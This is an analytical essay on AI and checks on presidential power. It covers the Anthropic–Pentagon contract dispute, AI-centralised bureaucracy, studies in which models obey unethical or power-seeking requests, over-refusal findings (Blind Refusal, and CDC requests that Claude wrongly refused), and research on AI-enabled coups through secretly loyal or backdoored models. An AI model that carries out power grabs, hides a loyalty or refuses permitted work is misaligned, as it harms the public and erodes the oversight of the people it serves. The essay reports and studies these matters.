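A contract term also need not slow anyone down in a crisis. The parties negotiate it when the government approves the system, which is the least hurried of the three levels of decision. If the term is clear, commanders know long before an operation which jobs need a different tool.

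### The case against

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. A company's limits also reflect the values of whoever runs it. Americans who welcome a ban on mass surveillance might object if a supplier refused to let its model help defend an ally or enforce a law that the supplier's owners disliked. The public has no vote on a company's usage policy, whereas its elected representatives in Congress can debate and amend a statute.

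The military must also be able to rely on its tools. Neither "mass surveillance" nor autonomy in a weapon has a sharp boundary. Thayer complains that a supplier with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. The quarrel over the overseas mission gives this some support, although Anthropic did not try to stop the use and soon withdrew any objection. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which would be useless during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits themselves.

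The objection that a supplier's limits amount to a veto is weaker than the complaint about reliability. A supplier can block an operation only if the government has no substitute, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that in February Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the Pentagon did not want these forbidden uses, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice. It gave up a product whose capabilities Hegseth called "exquisite" mainly to establish who decides how the military could use it.

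### What other companies accepted

One company's refusal may only move the work elsewhere, because the government has other suppliers. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Hegseth had told Amodei that the other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI's agreement permitted all lawful purposes, but the company said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the independent direction of autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would run its own safety software. The weapons limit it published applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, while Anthropic's applied regardless of Pentagon policy. A contract that refers to Pentagon policy would permit more as soon as the Pentagon loosened that policy, without renegotiation.

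In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is not strong evidence. Software run by the supplier could in principle restrain a government more than a written promise can, if the software can block requests. There is no public information on whether OpenAI's software blocks requests on classified systems.

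Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would find those limits hard to avoid. But each developer has a reason to give way first, because the company that does so gets the contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. It estimated that the February and March measures, if they took full effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

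### Promises on paper and limits in the model

A usage policy is a promise by the customer. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude, so it has no direct way to discover a breach. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores how risky each request looks, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The company seems to have pieced together what it knew about the overseas mission from sources outside the system. As a check on government, a contractual limit therefore depends on officials obeying it, or on someone telling the company that they have not.

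Training, by contrast, shapes what the model will do before the customer receives it. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological or chemical weapons, and to weigh broader values such as privacy. Such limits apply to each action and add almost no delay. An agency cannot waive them by signing a form, as it can with many of its own rules.

The two courts' descriptions of this power are hard to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk. Much of the difference is about timing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change a deployed model, but the majority thought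 it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates. Anthropic could train a future Claude to refuse targeting work, but the Pentagon would test that version first and could reject it.

Trained refusals are also sometimes mistaken. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal delays a health agency's work, but during an attack it could lead to deaths. The user may be unable to tell whether a refusal is intended or a fault, and has no one to appeal to on the spot.

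A model also lacks the information to enforce either of Anthropic's two limits reliably. Mass surveillance consists of many small tasks, such as matching a face or summarising one person's movements, and each may be lawful police work. A model that handles one file at a time cannot determine whether the user has a warrant, or whether a million other copies are processing the rest of the population. A model that proposes a target for a weapon may have no information about whether an officer will study the proposal or approve it in two seconds. Claude's work on targeting in Iran apparently fell outside Anthropic's prohibition because people approved the strikes, however quickly they had to decide.

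Training a model to refuse is better suited to acts that are wrong in almost any setting, such as designing a nerve agent, because the model needs little context to recognise them. It can also make some abuses less convenient, for example by forcing an official to split a plainly unlawful request into harmless-looking parts. A determined government could still switch to another supplier, or take a model with published weights and train the refusals out of it.

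The September ruling adds a legal risk for a company that tries to limit how the government uses its AI. The majority counted Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms through training as part of what made it a supply-chain risk. By that reasoning, a supplier whose model refuses requests faces more legal risk than one that only writes a limit into the contract, although refusals restrain the government more.

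## Could AI itself weaken the existing checks?

Presidents depend on thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, delay or talk to journalists. If AI agents did much of this work, a president could become harder to restrain even if every statute and court ruling stayed the same.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave the fullest version of this argument in an October 2025 lecture. He described five mechanisms: more frequent emergencies, full enforcement of the law, mass government messaging, secret AI systems, and central control of the bureaucracy. The first four extend what a president can do, and the last gives the president more control over how officials do it. He thought all five needed only existing technology or tools a few years away. Each depends on both an existing legal rule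 and a technical change.

### Emergencies that do not end

Emergency statutes already let the president act first, and courts tend to defer. In Rozenshtein's account, this was tolerable because emergencies were rare and ended. But AI makes it easier to attack power grids, banks and water systems, so the threat could become permanent. He imagines a cyberattack that passes within 48 hours, while the monitoring of internet traffic and bank transactions that began in response continues. The president's own AI systems might also be the ones that assess whether the danger has passed.

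So far this is a forecast, as AI attacks did not cause the rise in emergency declarations in 2025. The courts have also been less compliant than he expected. He cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of this power, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down. But that case concerned trade, and judges would probably defer much more during a real attack on the grid.

### Enforcing every law

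In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies must choose how to use limited resources. If AI reduced the resources needed for enforcement, that reason would weaken, and a president would have a stronger claim that the duty to execute the laws permits full enforcement. Rozenshtein adds that the usual constitutional objections might fail, because software that treats identical violations identically could satisfy equal protection, and software that makes fewer mistakes than officials could satisfy due process.

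To enforce laws fully, the government would have to detect violations and then act on them. Detection is well advanced. Federal and state police use Clearview AI, a face recognition service that holds more than 60 billion images. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and reports that several American police departments have used software to predict crime. Acting on violations is harder to automate. A program could flag everyone who has overstayed a visa, but the government would still need officers to arrest them, places to hold them and, in most cases, hearings before it could deport them. Full enforcement is therefore more likely to start with penalties that an agency can impose by letter, such as a tax demand or a cut in benefits.

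Selective enforcement may be the greater danger. If software found some violation by almost everyone, an administration could charge only its opponents, and every charge would be accurate. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution need some evidence that prosecutors did not charge similar people before they can see the government's files. That evidence would be in the complete list of violators, which the government would hold.

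### Mass messaging

The First Amendment restricts government censorship but not the government's own speech. Cost used to limit how much the government could say, but AI can now write a different message for every citizen at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads, alongside invented local statistics, that the congressional investigation threatens police funding. A neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads that the investigation is a partisan attack on due process.

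His evidence comes from China. Documents leaked in August 2025 described a system built by the company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He reports that the Chinese government used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan, but he does not estimate how many people it persuaded.

American law also limits such a campaign more than he acknowledges. In his scenario, officials get social media companies to bury news of hearings and court rulings. Officials may ask for this, but in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend their appropriations on unauthorised propaganda, which the Government Accountability Office takes to include covert messages. Neither rule would stop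 an openly labelled campaign, however large.

### The double black box

Rozenshtein relies on Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, for the secrecy mechanism. She summarised her theory in a Just Security article, *The Double Black Box*, and developed it in a 2025 book of the same name. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides national security decisions from the public and most of Congress. The inner box is the AI system, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot tell why it made a recommendation. An inspector with a security clearance can get past the secrecy and still not learn why the system picked a particular target.

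In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt published by the Miller Center, Deeks explains how AI can weaken government lawyers' oversight. A lawyer reviewing a raid can ask the planners what they considered, but cannot easily find out which factors influenced a model's output. It is also hard to check whether the training data included material that the government collected without a required warrant, especially if a contractor trained the model. Engineers make choices that used to belong to lawyers and policymakers when they decide which outcomes the system should favour.

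AI also makes blame harder to assign. Outsiders already struggle to tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a given drone strike. If an AI system contributed to a mistaken strike, they must also work out whether the fault lay with its developer, the people who trained it or the officer who relied on it. Congress may not even know there is something to investigate. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) gives the example of legislators who do not know whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool. The CIA has since produced a report without human involvement.

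*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces a "capability-accountability trap" back to 1887. New technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for courts and Congress to understand. Legal review then shifts from substance to procedure, and the accumulating procedures slow agencies without bringing them under democratic control. If Caputo is right, extra paperwork for AI systems could increase the harm from delay while doing little to reduce the harm from errors.

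The inner box is also less unusual than the metaphor suggests. Nobody can see inside a general's mind, and a general's explanation may be mistaken or false. Deeks herself describes a case without AI in which the office of the director of national intelligence misunderstood the National Security Agency's surveillance tools and misinformed the surveillance court. But investigators with access to a model can run it again on the same evidence, or on a thousand altered versions, to see what changes its answer.

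Secrecy therefore matters more than opacity, because nobody can run such tests without access. The secrecy is also partly a choice. Patel points out that the government has released redacted surveillance court opinions about programmes it had long hidden, so it could probably disclose more about AI too. She hoped to build on Biden's 2024 memorandum, which required annual inventories of high-impact national security AI and public versions of some oversight reports, but Trump has since rescinded it.

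### Central control of the bureaucracy

The legal basis for central control is the president's power to direct and dismiss officials, which the Supreme Court widened in *Slaughter*. Until now, no president could use that power to supervise nearly three million employees. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts that checks every memo against the president's likely wishes. The president would review a sample of the model's decisions to keep it accurate. Federal employees have little privacy in their work communications, so the Fourth Amendment would permit most of the monitoring.

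His real example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which in early 2025 asked federal employees to describe their week's work. In the lecture he said that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to assess whether the work was critical. He was more cautious that December in a conversation with Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, published as Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He said he did not know how far DOGE had got, and called it "a sort of shambles". The episode is evidence that an administration wanted such a tool, but not that the tool gave anyone control.

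Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn preferences that a president may not have. In September 2025, US forces attacked a boat suspected of carrying drugs and then struck it a second time. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if he could have avoided bad publicity. He conceded that a model would add least in such prominent cases, but expected it to matter more in routine work. He said the government could already build a model to score every asylum application, and a president could then make the whole system stricter or more lenient by changing one setting. He was also content with the smaller claim that AI continues a trend that began with Lincoln's telegraph, and that even a 10 per cent gain in presidential power would be serious.

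In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, expects the main gain to come from information flowing up to the president. DiNapoli imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on classified and unclassified data from across the government and advises the president directly. This would weaken the departments in a different way, because a president would no longer depend on cabinet members to learn what was happening. It would also create a risk of error if the model's advice were slanted toward what the president wanted to hear.

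### What people do when they refuse or talk

President Richard Nixon's White House kept a list of political enemies, but the Treasury secretary and the IRS commissioner declined to base tax audits on it. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that Nixon could have dismissed both officials. But they believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully, and the IRS had a strong tradition of independence. Dismissing them would also have drawn attention to the list, so their refusal could restrain the president even though they had no job protection.

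O'Keefe and colleagues list several reasons why subordinates resist. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and people have their own moral and political commitments. Soldiers must also disobey clearly unlawful orders. Subordinates who do not resist may still disclose what they know. O'Keefe and colleagues credit employees and officers who spoke up with exposing the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the massacre at My Lai.

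My Lai also shows how unreliable this check is. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and most of the men who were ordered to shoot obeyed. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saved a few villagers by landing between them and the soldiers. He reported the killings, but the army concealed them. A serious investigation began only a year later, after Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the massacre from others, wrote to members of Congress and the Pentagon.

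AI can weaken this check by reducing the number of people involved, even if a person still approves every action. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system used in Iran, can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each analyst independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a crime. The chance that at least one would report it would be 86 per cent among 2,000 analysts but 2 per cent among 20. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real analysts influence one another and not all of them would see the evidence.

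### Would an AI agent refuse?

If AI agents replaced the remaining people too, the outcome would depend on how developers had built the agents. An AI agent has no career to protect and no fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government AI agents for obedience and secrecy unless the law requires otherwise. They think officials might give these agents the most controversial jobs for that reason.

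Experiments partly support this. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to instructions from someone else, some of which called for cheating. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding a specific prohibition reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

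A more direct test, *PowerBench* (2026), gave 24 models requests for help in shifting power. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to increase the user's own power, 14.5 per cent of requests to take power from someone else, and 23.6 per cent of requests to do both. They refused more often when the request concerned government, but this was also broadly true of the harmless requests used for comparison. The average refusal rate ranged from 1.3 per cent for the most compliant model to 35.2 per cent for the least, so an agency that wanted little resistance could choose a supplier whose model rarely refuses.

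Models also refuse to help with things that a conscientious official might do. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families on requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd, open to a justified exception or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. They usually discussed what was wrong with the rule, but often refused anyway. An employee who wanted to expose a crime despite an unlawful secrecy order might therefore get no help from such a model. Current models' refusals depend too little on whether the person giving the order or making the rule has any right to do so.

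### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, considers what might happen if a leader no longer needed human cooperation. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the state running. The study identifies three routes by which AI could let a very small group seize power without them, even in an established democracy.

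One way AI could weaken the existing checks is if a head of government or a military commander replaced people with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. This assumes that AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, including using physical force, and that the law and the other commanders let one person control the systems' instructions. The leader would not have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

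Another is secret loyalty, in which someone who controls an AI developer trains its models to secretly serve that person, and the government then installs them in its armed forces. The plan works only if the government's tests fail to detect the loyalty and enough critical systems depend on those models. Judge Lin rejected a similar fear about Anthropic, a warning that a government can also use this risk as a pretext.

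The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or a government have sole use of systems that far outperform everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They would need to use that lead to take control before anyone noticed or caught up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a lead could grow. Developers use their most advanced systems internally first and can use them for AI research, so the leading company may pull further ahead. Little public information exists about this internal use, so it is hard to establish whether the danger is real.

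All three routes are forecasts that assume AI will outperform people at most of the relevant work. In 2026 people still guard the ministries, staff the prisons and make up nearly all of the infantry. Open loyalty is the closest to ordinary government, because a president already commands the armed forces and could lawfully acquire obedient systems one contract at a time. The illegal step would come only at the end, when few people could still refuse.

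### Reasons to doubt the argument

Civil servants also obstruct lawful policy. In 2020 James Jeffrey, the departing American envoy for Syria, said officials had hidden from their leaders how many troops remained there after Trump ordered a withdrawal. Whether or not the withdrawal was wise, these unelected officials were obstructing an elected president. Goldsmith asks why tighter presidential control would be dictatorial if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. An agent that carried out every lawful order and refused every unlawful one would be better than the present bureaucracy. Rozenshtein replies that nobody is sure how to build one, and the results from *PowerBench* and *Blind Refusal* support him.

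AI systems can also leave better evidence than people do. Officials can agree on something in person without writing it down, but an AI agent's instructions and outputs can be logged automatically. DiNapoli thinks that some of a presidential model's records would fall under the Presidential Records Act, and that Congress could make the model's funding conditional on preserving them. A future prosecutor might then know exactly who ordered what. But the executive decides whether to keep and classify most such logs, and an overseer has to know enough to ask for them, whereas a whistleblower comes forward without being asked.

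Congress, the courts and citizens can use AI too. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it could help legislators draft and negotiate laws faster, and help people defend their rights. It would be most useful where the information is already public, as with thousands of pages of contracts. It cannot create a majority in Congress or obtain a document that an agency withholds, and the executive has many more tasks to use AI for.

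Companies and foreign allies may also restrain a government that needs their help, as Deeks argued in a lecture described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). In 2025, Patel doubted that technology companies would do so, because they were pressing for more military AI. Anthropic's refusal seven months later was an exception to her prediction, though the Pentagon's response may discourage other companies.

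The most practical objection is that governments adopt technology slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged in May 2026 that advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Goldsmith is very sceptical that the government could centralise control in this way within three to five years. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that agencies use AI for surveillance and targeting, that it lets fewer people do some of this work, and that current models often comply with improper requests. Permanent AI emergencies, full enforcement and a model that speaks for the president remain predictions.

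But adoption is uneven. The IRS was still writing risk assessments for its AI systems in the same year that US forces used Maven in Iran. Taxpayers can appeal a decision, but people affected by a secret operation depend far more on insiders who are willing to refuse to take part or to speak out.

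## Does constraining the executive cost lives in a crisis?

Any check that delays a government's actions can also delay the protection they give people. Defenders of a strong executive therefore argue that checks cause deaths in a crisis. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he called slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Both the argument and some of the replies to it are much older than AI.

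### The case for a free hand

The English philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), held that rulers need prerogative, the power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". A legislature does not always sit, is usually too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. A sensible law can also do harm if officials apply it rigidly. In Locke's example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but someone may have to pull it down to stop a fire next door from spreading.

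Locke also held that rulers may use prerogative only for the people's benefit, and that where the law is silent they may decide only until the legislature can meet. If a ruler abuses the power, the people may restrict it by statute, and Locke denied that this takes anything that belonged to the ruler. He saw a danger even in good rulers, because people let them exceed the law and worse successors then cite the precedent. But he had no institution to decide whether a ruler had used the power rightly. The king chose when Parliament met, and if the two quarrelled there was "no judge on earth" between them. Today Congress can meet without the president's permission, and courts can hear disputes about presidential power. Locke's point about absent legislators is therefore weaker now, but his point that laws cannot foresee every emergency applies to AI at least as well as to fires.

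In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton (1788) argued for a single president because one person can decide faster and keep secrets better than a group. He opposed both dividing the office between two or more people and making the president get a council's consent. He accepted slowness in Congress, writing that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes members think and restrains the majority. He saw no such benefit within the executive, least of all in war. He also thought a council hides mistakes, since each member can blame the others, whereas the public can watch a single person. His reasoning counts against a board inside the Pentagon that could overrule the president, but it gives little support to a president who wants to escape Congress or the courts.

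The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule do extend the argument to Congress and the courts. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they criticised the view that judges should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. They developed their alternative in a 2007 book, *Terror in the Balance*. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) reproduces its main passages. The book starts from a trade-off between security and liberty. A government can have more of both by correcting wasteful policies. Once it has done so, it is at what they call the security-liberty frontier, where any gain in security reduces liberty. They argue that an emergency makes security more valuable, so a sensible government gives up some liberty until the danger passes.

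This trade-off alone does not explain why judges should defer to the executive, so Posner and Vermeule also argue that judges know less than the executive about the threat and how to counter it, and therefore cannot reliably tell good emergency policies from bad ones. Even when the government makes a mistake, they argue, judicial intervention may make things worse. They conclude that judges should accept any measure that has a rational basis.

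Posner (2013) argues similarly in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* that if Congress tries to hold hearings, debate and vote in the middle of an attack, it will either fail to act or pass a bill its members have not read. Agencies will also withhold intelligence from outsiders because they fear leaks. Posner thinks elections give a president good reason to use the extra freedom well, because voters can see whether terrorists kill people even if they can't see how the government fights terrorism.

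Posner and Vermeule also answered the objection that frightened officials overreact, arguing that fear can also overcome inertia and that judges get frightened too. To critics who say that majorities protect themselves at the expense of minorities, they replied that majorities might equally demand too much liberty. They found no evidence in the history of American security policy that emergency measures become permanent. The emergencies that presidents renew every year are only weak evidence against this finding, since most are sanctions programmes.

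Other critics pointed out that governments are often not at the frontier. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replied that this is consistent with the trade-off thesis, which applies only once a government reaches the frontier. He is right, but his reply limits what the thesis implies about checks. If a policy wastes both security and liberty, anyone who finds the waste can improve both. The dispute is then about whether judges and legislators can find it.

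Posner defends giving the executive the benefit of the doubt, at least in the short term, but accepts that a second al-Qaeda attack ten years after the first would justify less deference because officials would know more. That limit would have mattered in *Korematsu*, where the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim of urgency more than two years after the army removed Japanese Americans from their homes. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes that courts stop deferring when they have reason to believe that officials have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. But this rule would have helped in *Korematsu* only if the judges could have obtained the intelligence that government lawyers withheld.

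### Procedures for people in a hurry

Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, wrote the main reply to Posner and Vermeule. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes 2009) begins with his daughter, who was in a coma after a fall and needed a blood transfusion. One nurse read the blood type aloud from the bag and another read it from the chart, then they swapped and did it again. Both knew that delay could kill her, but they took the extra seconds because the wrong blood could also kill her, and people under pressure make that kind of mistake.

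Holmes argues that practised procedures help people in emergencies. Under stress people freeze, fixate on one danger and miss another, and are slow to admit mistakes. Procedures guard against this and let a team work together without discussion. He cites intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two-thirds within three months after the units adopted a five-step checklist. The case also shows that rules can get in the way, because a federal research-protection office then prohibited the checklist on the ground that patients and staff had not consented to it.

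Posner replies that rules work for events that recur. Hospitals have given millions of transfusions, but nobody had experienced anything like the attacks of September 2001, and officials did not know how many attackers remained or what they planned. Even a good rule has exceptions. A doctor who must always wash her hands won't do so if the tap water is contaminated. Posner adds that hospitals can develop their procedures in public because they have no adversary who could exploit them, while terrorists would benefit from knowing how the government watches and questions them.

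Holmes anticipated part of this by separating urgency from novelty. A transfusion is urgent but familiar, so a fixed script works. The threat of nuclear terrorism was new in 2001, but it would last for decades, which left time to consult. For that kind of problem he recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. Posner's argument is most convincing when a threat is both urgent and new, as in the days after the attacks, and weakens as officials learn more. An attack by AI agents on the electricity grid could also be urgent and new at first.

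Posner also points out that the Bush administration had detailed procedures of its own, including one for waterboarding that specified how many seconds interrogators could restrict a prisoner's breathing. This example helps Holmes more than Posner seems to have intended, because it shows that a procedure makes people act consistently even if what they do is wrong. The nurses' script works because the hospital wants the patient to get the right blood. If the people who write the rules have chosen a bad policy, someone else has to stop it.

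For this reason Holmes wants outsiders to be able to demand an explanation. He accepts that the executive knows more than judges do, but argues that this does not show it does better alone than with judges and legislators who can question it. He thinks officials who never have to give good reasons will soon stop having them. He also rejects the idea that checks protect only liberty, because most decisions about terrorism trade one kind of security for another. Police who arrest a suspect early may lose the rest of the network, and an Arabic-speaking agent the CIA sends to Iraq cannot work elsewhere. In a passage that NYU Law quotes, Holmes wrote that weaker checks had given the Bush administration the flexibility to "shoot first and aim afterward".

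The weaker of Holmes's two main examples is the invasion of Iraq, which he blames on a lack of serious debate. Congress voted to authorise the invasion in October 2002, five months before it began. That check failed partly because, according to Holmes, officials misled members of Congress. A vote adds little protection if legislators cannot test the evidence. The prison at Guantánamo Bay supports his argument better. The United States paid bounties for captives in Afghanistan and Pakistan and did not give them even brief individual hearings. Holmes argues that it then wasted scarce interrogators on men who knew little or nothing. Hearings would not have delayed anything urgent, because the men were already in custody and could have been held until a decision.

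### When is review worth the wait?

Both sides accept that review prevents some mistakes and delays some good actions. They disagree about how often each happens and how much harm it does. A simple calculation can show which of these quantities matter most. The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose a government can either act at once or submit a proposed action to review:

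- *p* is the chance that the action is justified.
- *H* is the harm that an unjustified action would do.
- *d* is the chance that review stops an unjustified action.
- *c* is the loss for each hour that a justified action has to wait.
- *t* is the number of hours that review takes.
- *f* is the chance that review wrongly blocks a justified action.
- *B* is the loss if it does.

Without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*, the chance of an unjustified action multiplied by the harm it does. Review removes a share *d* of that loss. In return, justified actions bear a cost. Most of them go ahead after *t* hours and lose *ct*, while a fraction *f* never go ahead and lose *B*. Review lowers the expected loss when

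(1 − *p*)*dH* > *p*[(1 − *f*)*ct* + *fB*]

Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of being justified, so *p* = 0.9, and let *H* = 1,000, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 10 and *f* = 0. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, and the right side is 0.9 × 10 × *t* = 9*t*. Review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 5.6 hours. If the loss of 10 occurs every second instead of every hour, the limit is about 5.6 seconds.

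The next table changes one assumption at a time and sets *B* at 500 where it matters.

| Assumption | Longest review that still lowers the expected loss |
|---|---|
| Starting case (*p* = 0.9, *f* = 0) | 5.6 hours |
| Only half of such actions are justified (*p* = 0.5) | 50 hours |
| Almost all are justified (*p* = 0.99) | 30 minutes |
| Review wrongly blocks 5 per cent of justified actions (*f* = 0.05) | 3.2 hours |
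| Review wrongly blocks 10 per cent (*f* = 0.10) | 37 minutes |
| Review wrongly blocks 12 per cent (*f* = 0.12) | None, even if review is instant |

The results are very sensitive to *p*, and the official who wants to act is usually the one who estimates it. An official who is 99 per cent sure will resent any review longer than half an hour. But if such officials are right only 90 per cent of the time, a five-hour review would still be worthwhile. This is one reason to let someone other than that official assess how reliable an AI system's recommendations have been.

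Posner and Vermeule's claim about competence concerns *d* and *f*. With these numbers and *B* at 500, even an instant review helps only if the reviewer is at least 4.5 times as likely to stop an unjustified action as a justified one. A judge who cannot examine the evidence may not reach that ratio. The remedy could be to drop the review or to give the judge better access to the evidence, and the calculation does not show which is better.

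Holmes would object that officials in the calculation propose the same actions whether or not anyone will question them. If the prospect of review led them to drop half of their unjustified proposals before submitting them, the limit in the starting case would rise from 5.6 hours to 8.3. The limit could also fall if officials abandoned good ideas to avoid the paperwork.

Delay also doesn't always do the same harm each hour. If a mobile missile launcher will drive away at noon, a review that ends at 11.30 does no harm, but by 12.30 the opportunity is gone. In an epidemic the harm accelerates. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold. A mistake can also do far more harm than in the starting case. If a mistaken cyberattack could start a war and *H* were 100,000, a review of up to 23 days would be worthwhile, provided the harm from each hour of waiting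 stayed the same.

The harm from waiting depends most on when the review takes place. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month of an attack on the electricity grid, and a defensive AI system would prevent a loss of 1,000 in an attack. Testing the system for a month before use then leads to an expected loss of 10, the same as one hour of delay in the starting case. Approving a system for a type of work can therefore take far longer than approving an action during an attack.

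Adding up losses in this way also hides who bears them. Holmes complains that talk of trading liberty for security conceals that, after 2001, much of the liberty lost belonged to foreigners, while Americans hoped to gain the security. A president who answers only to American voters may give too little weight to *H* when it falls on a family abroad. Posner's argument about elections does not cover such families, because they cannot vote.

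### Do stronger emergency powers save lives?

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, report that more people die in natural disasters where the constitution gives the executive more power. This is the opposite of what one might expect if a free hand saved lives. Their data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations. Each observation is one country in a year when a natural disaster affected at least one person in every thousand.

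Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each country's constitution on two scales. One measures how easily the government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must agree, and which events justify it. The other measures the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared deaths, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income, form of government, region and year.

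More people died where the constitution gave the executive more powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. How hard it was to declare an emergency had no overall effect on deaths, although in some further tests, earthquakes and floods killed more people in countries where it was easy. The two researchers conclude that many governments use emergency powers for their own benefit. They give the suggestive example of Serbia, where the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people during the pandemic and then said that parliament could not meet, although the constitution required parliament to confirm the state of emergency.

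However, the higher death toll did not depend on whether the government had declared an emergency. Governments did so in only 23 per cent of the country-years, and the use of emergency powers can hardly explain deaths in the rest. Bjørnskov and Voigt think that the constitution influences how governments behave even without a declaration. It is at least as likely that the extra deaths result from other problems that are more common in countries whose constitutions grant sweeping emergency powers, such as corrupt building inspectors or officials who care little about the poor.

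This problem is called confounding: another factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither influences the other. The study adjusts for income and form of government, but it has only rough measures of how well a state functions. Constitutions also rarely change, so the 1,511 observations mostly compare the same 122 countries with one another repeatedly. The researchers checked whether countries with more disasters had written more permissive constitutions and found no sign of it, which removes one alternative explanation but not the others.

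A larger study of floods has a similar difficulty. Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, analysed more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018. Countries with peace and accountable, effective institutions had far fewer deaths, even after allowing for economic development. The researchers estimate that average flood mortality would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand on democracy, quality of institutions and peace, though they stress that this figure needs caution. The estimate also combines the effects of all three, and a country that adopted New Zealand's constitutional limits on ministers would not necessarily gain the rest, such as its skilled engineers.

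Examples from Libya and Bangladesh suggest that accountability works mainly before a disaster. Storm Daniel killed more than 10,000 people in Libya in 2023 after years of civil conflict had left dams in poor repair. Bangladesh reduced flood deaths by investing in warnings and evacuation over decades, and moved millions of people to safety before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. One party dominated the Bangladeshi parliament by then, so the success may owe more to competent administration than to checks on the prime minister. Neither country's outcome depended on whether someone had to approve an emergency order.

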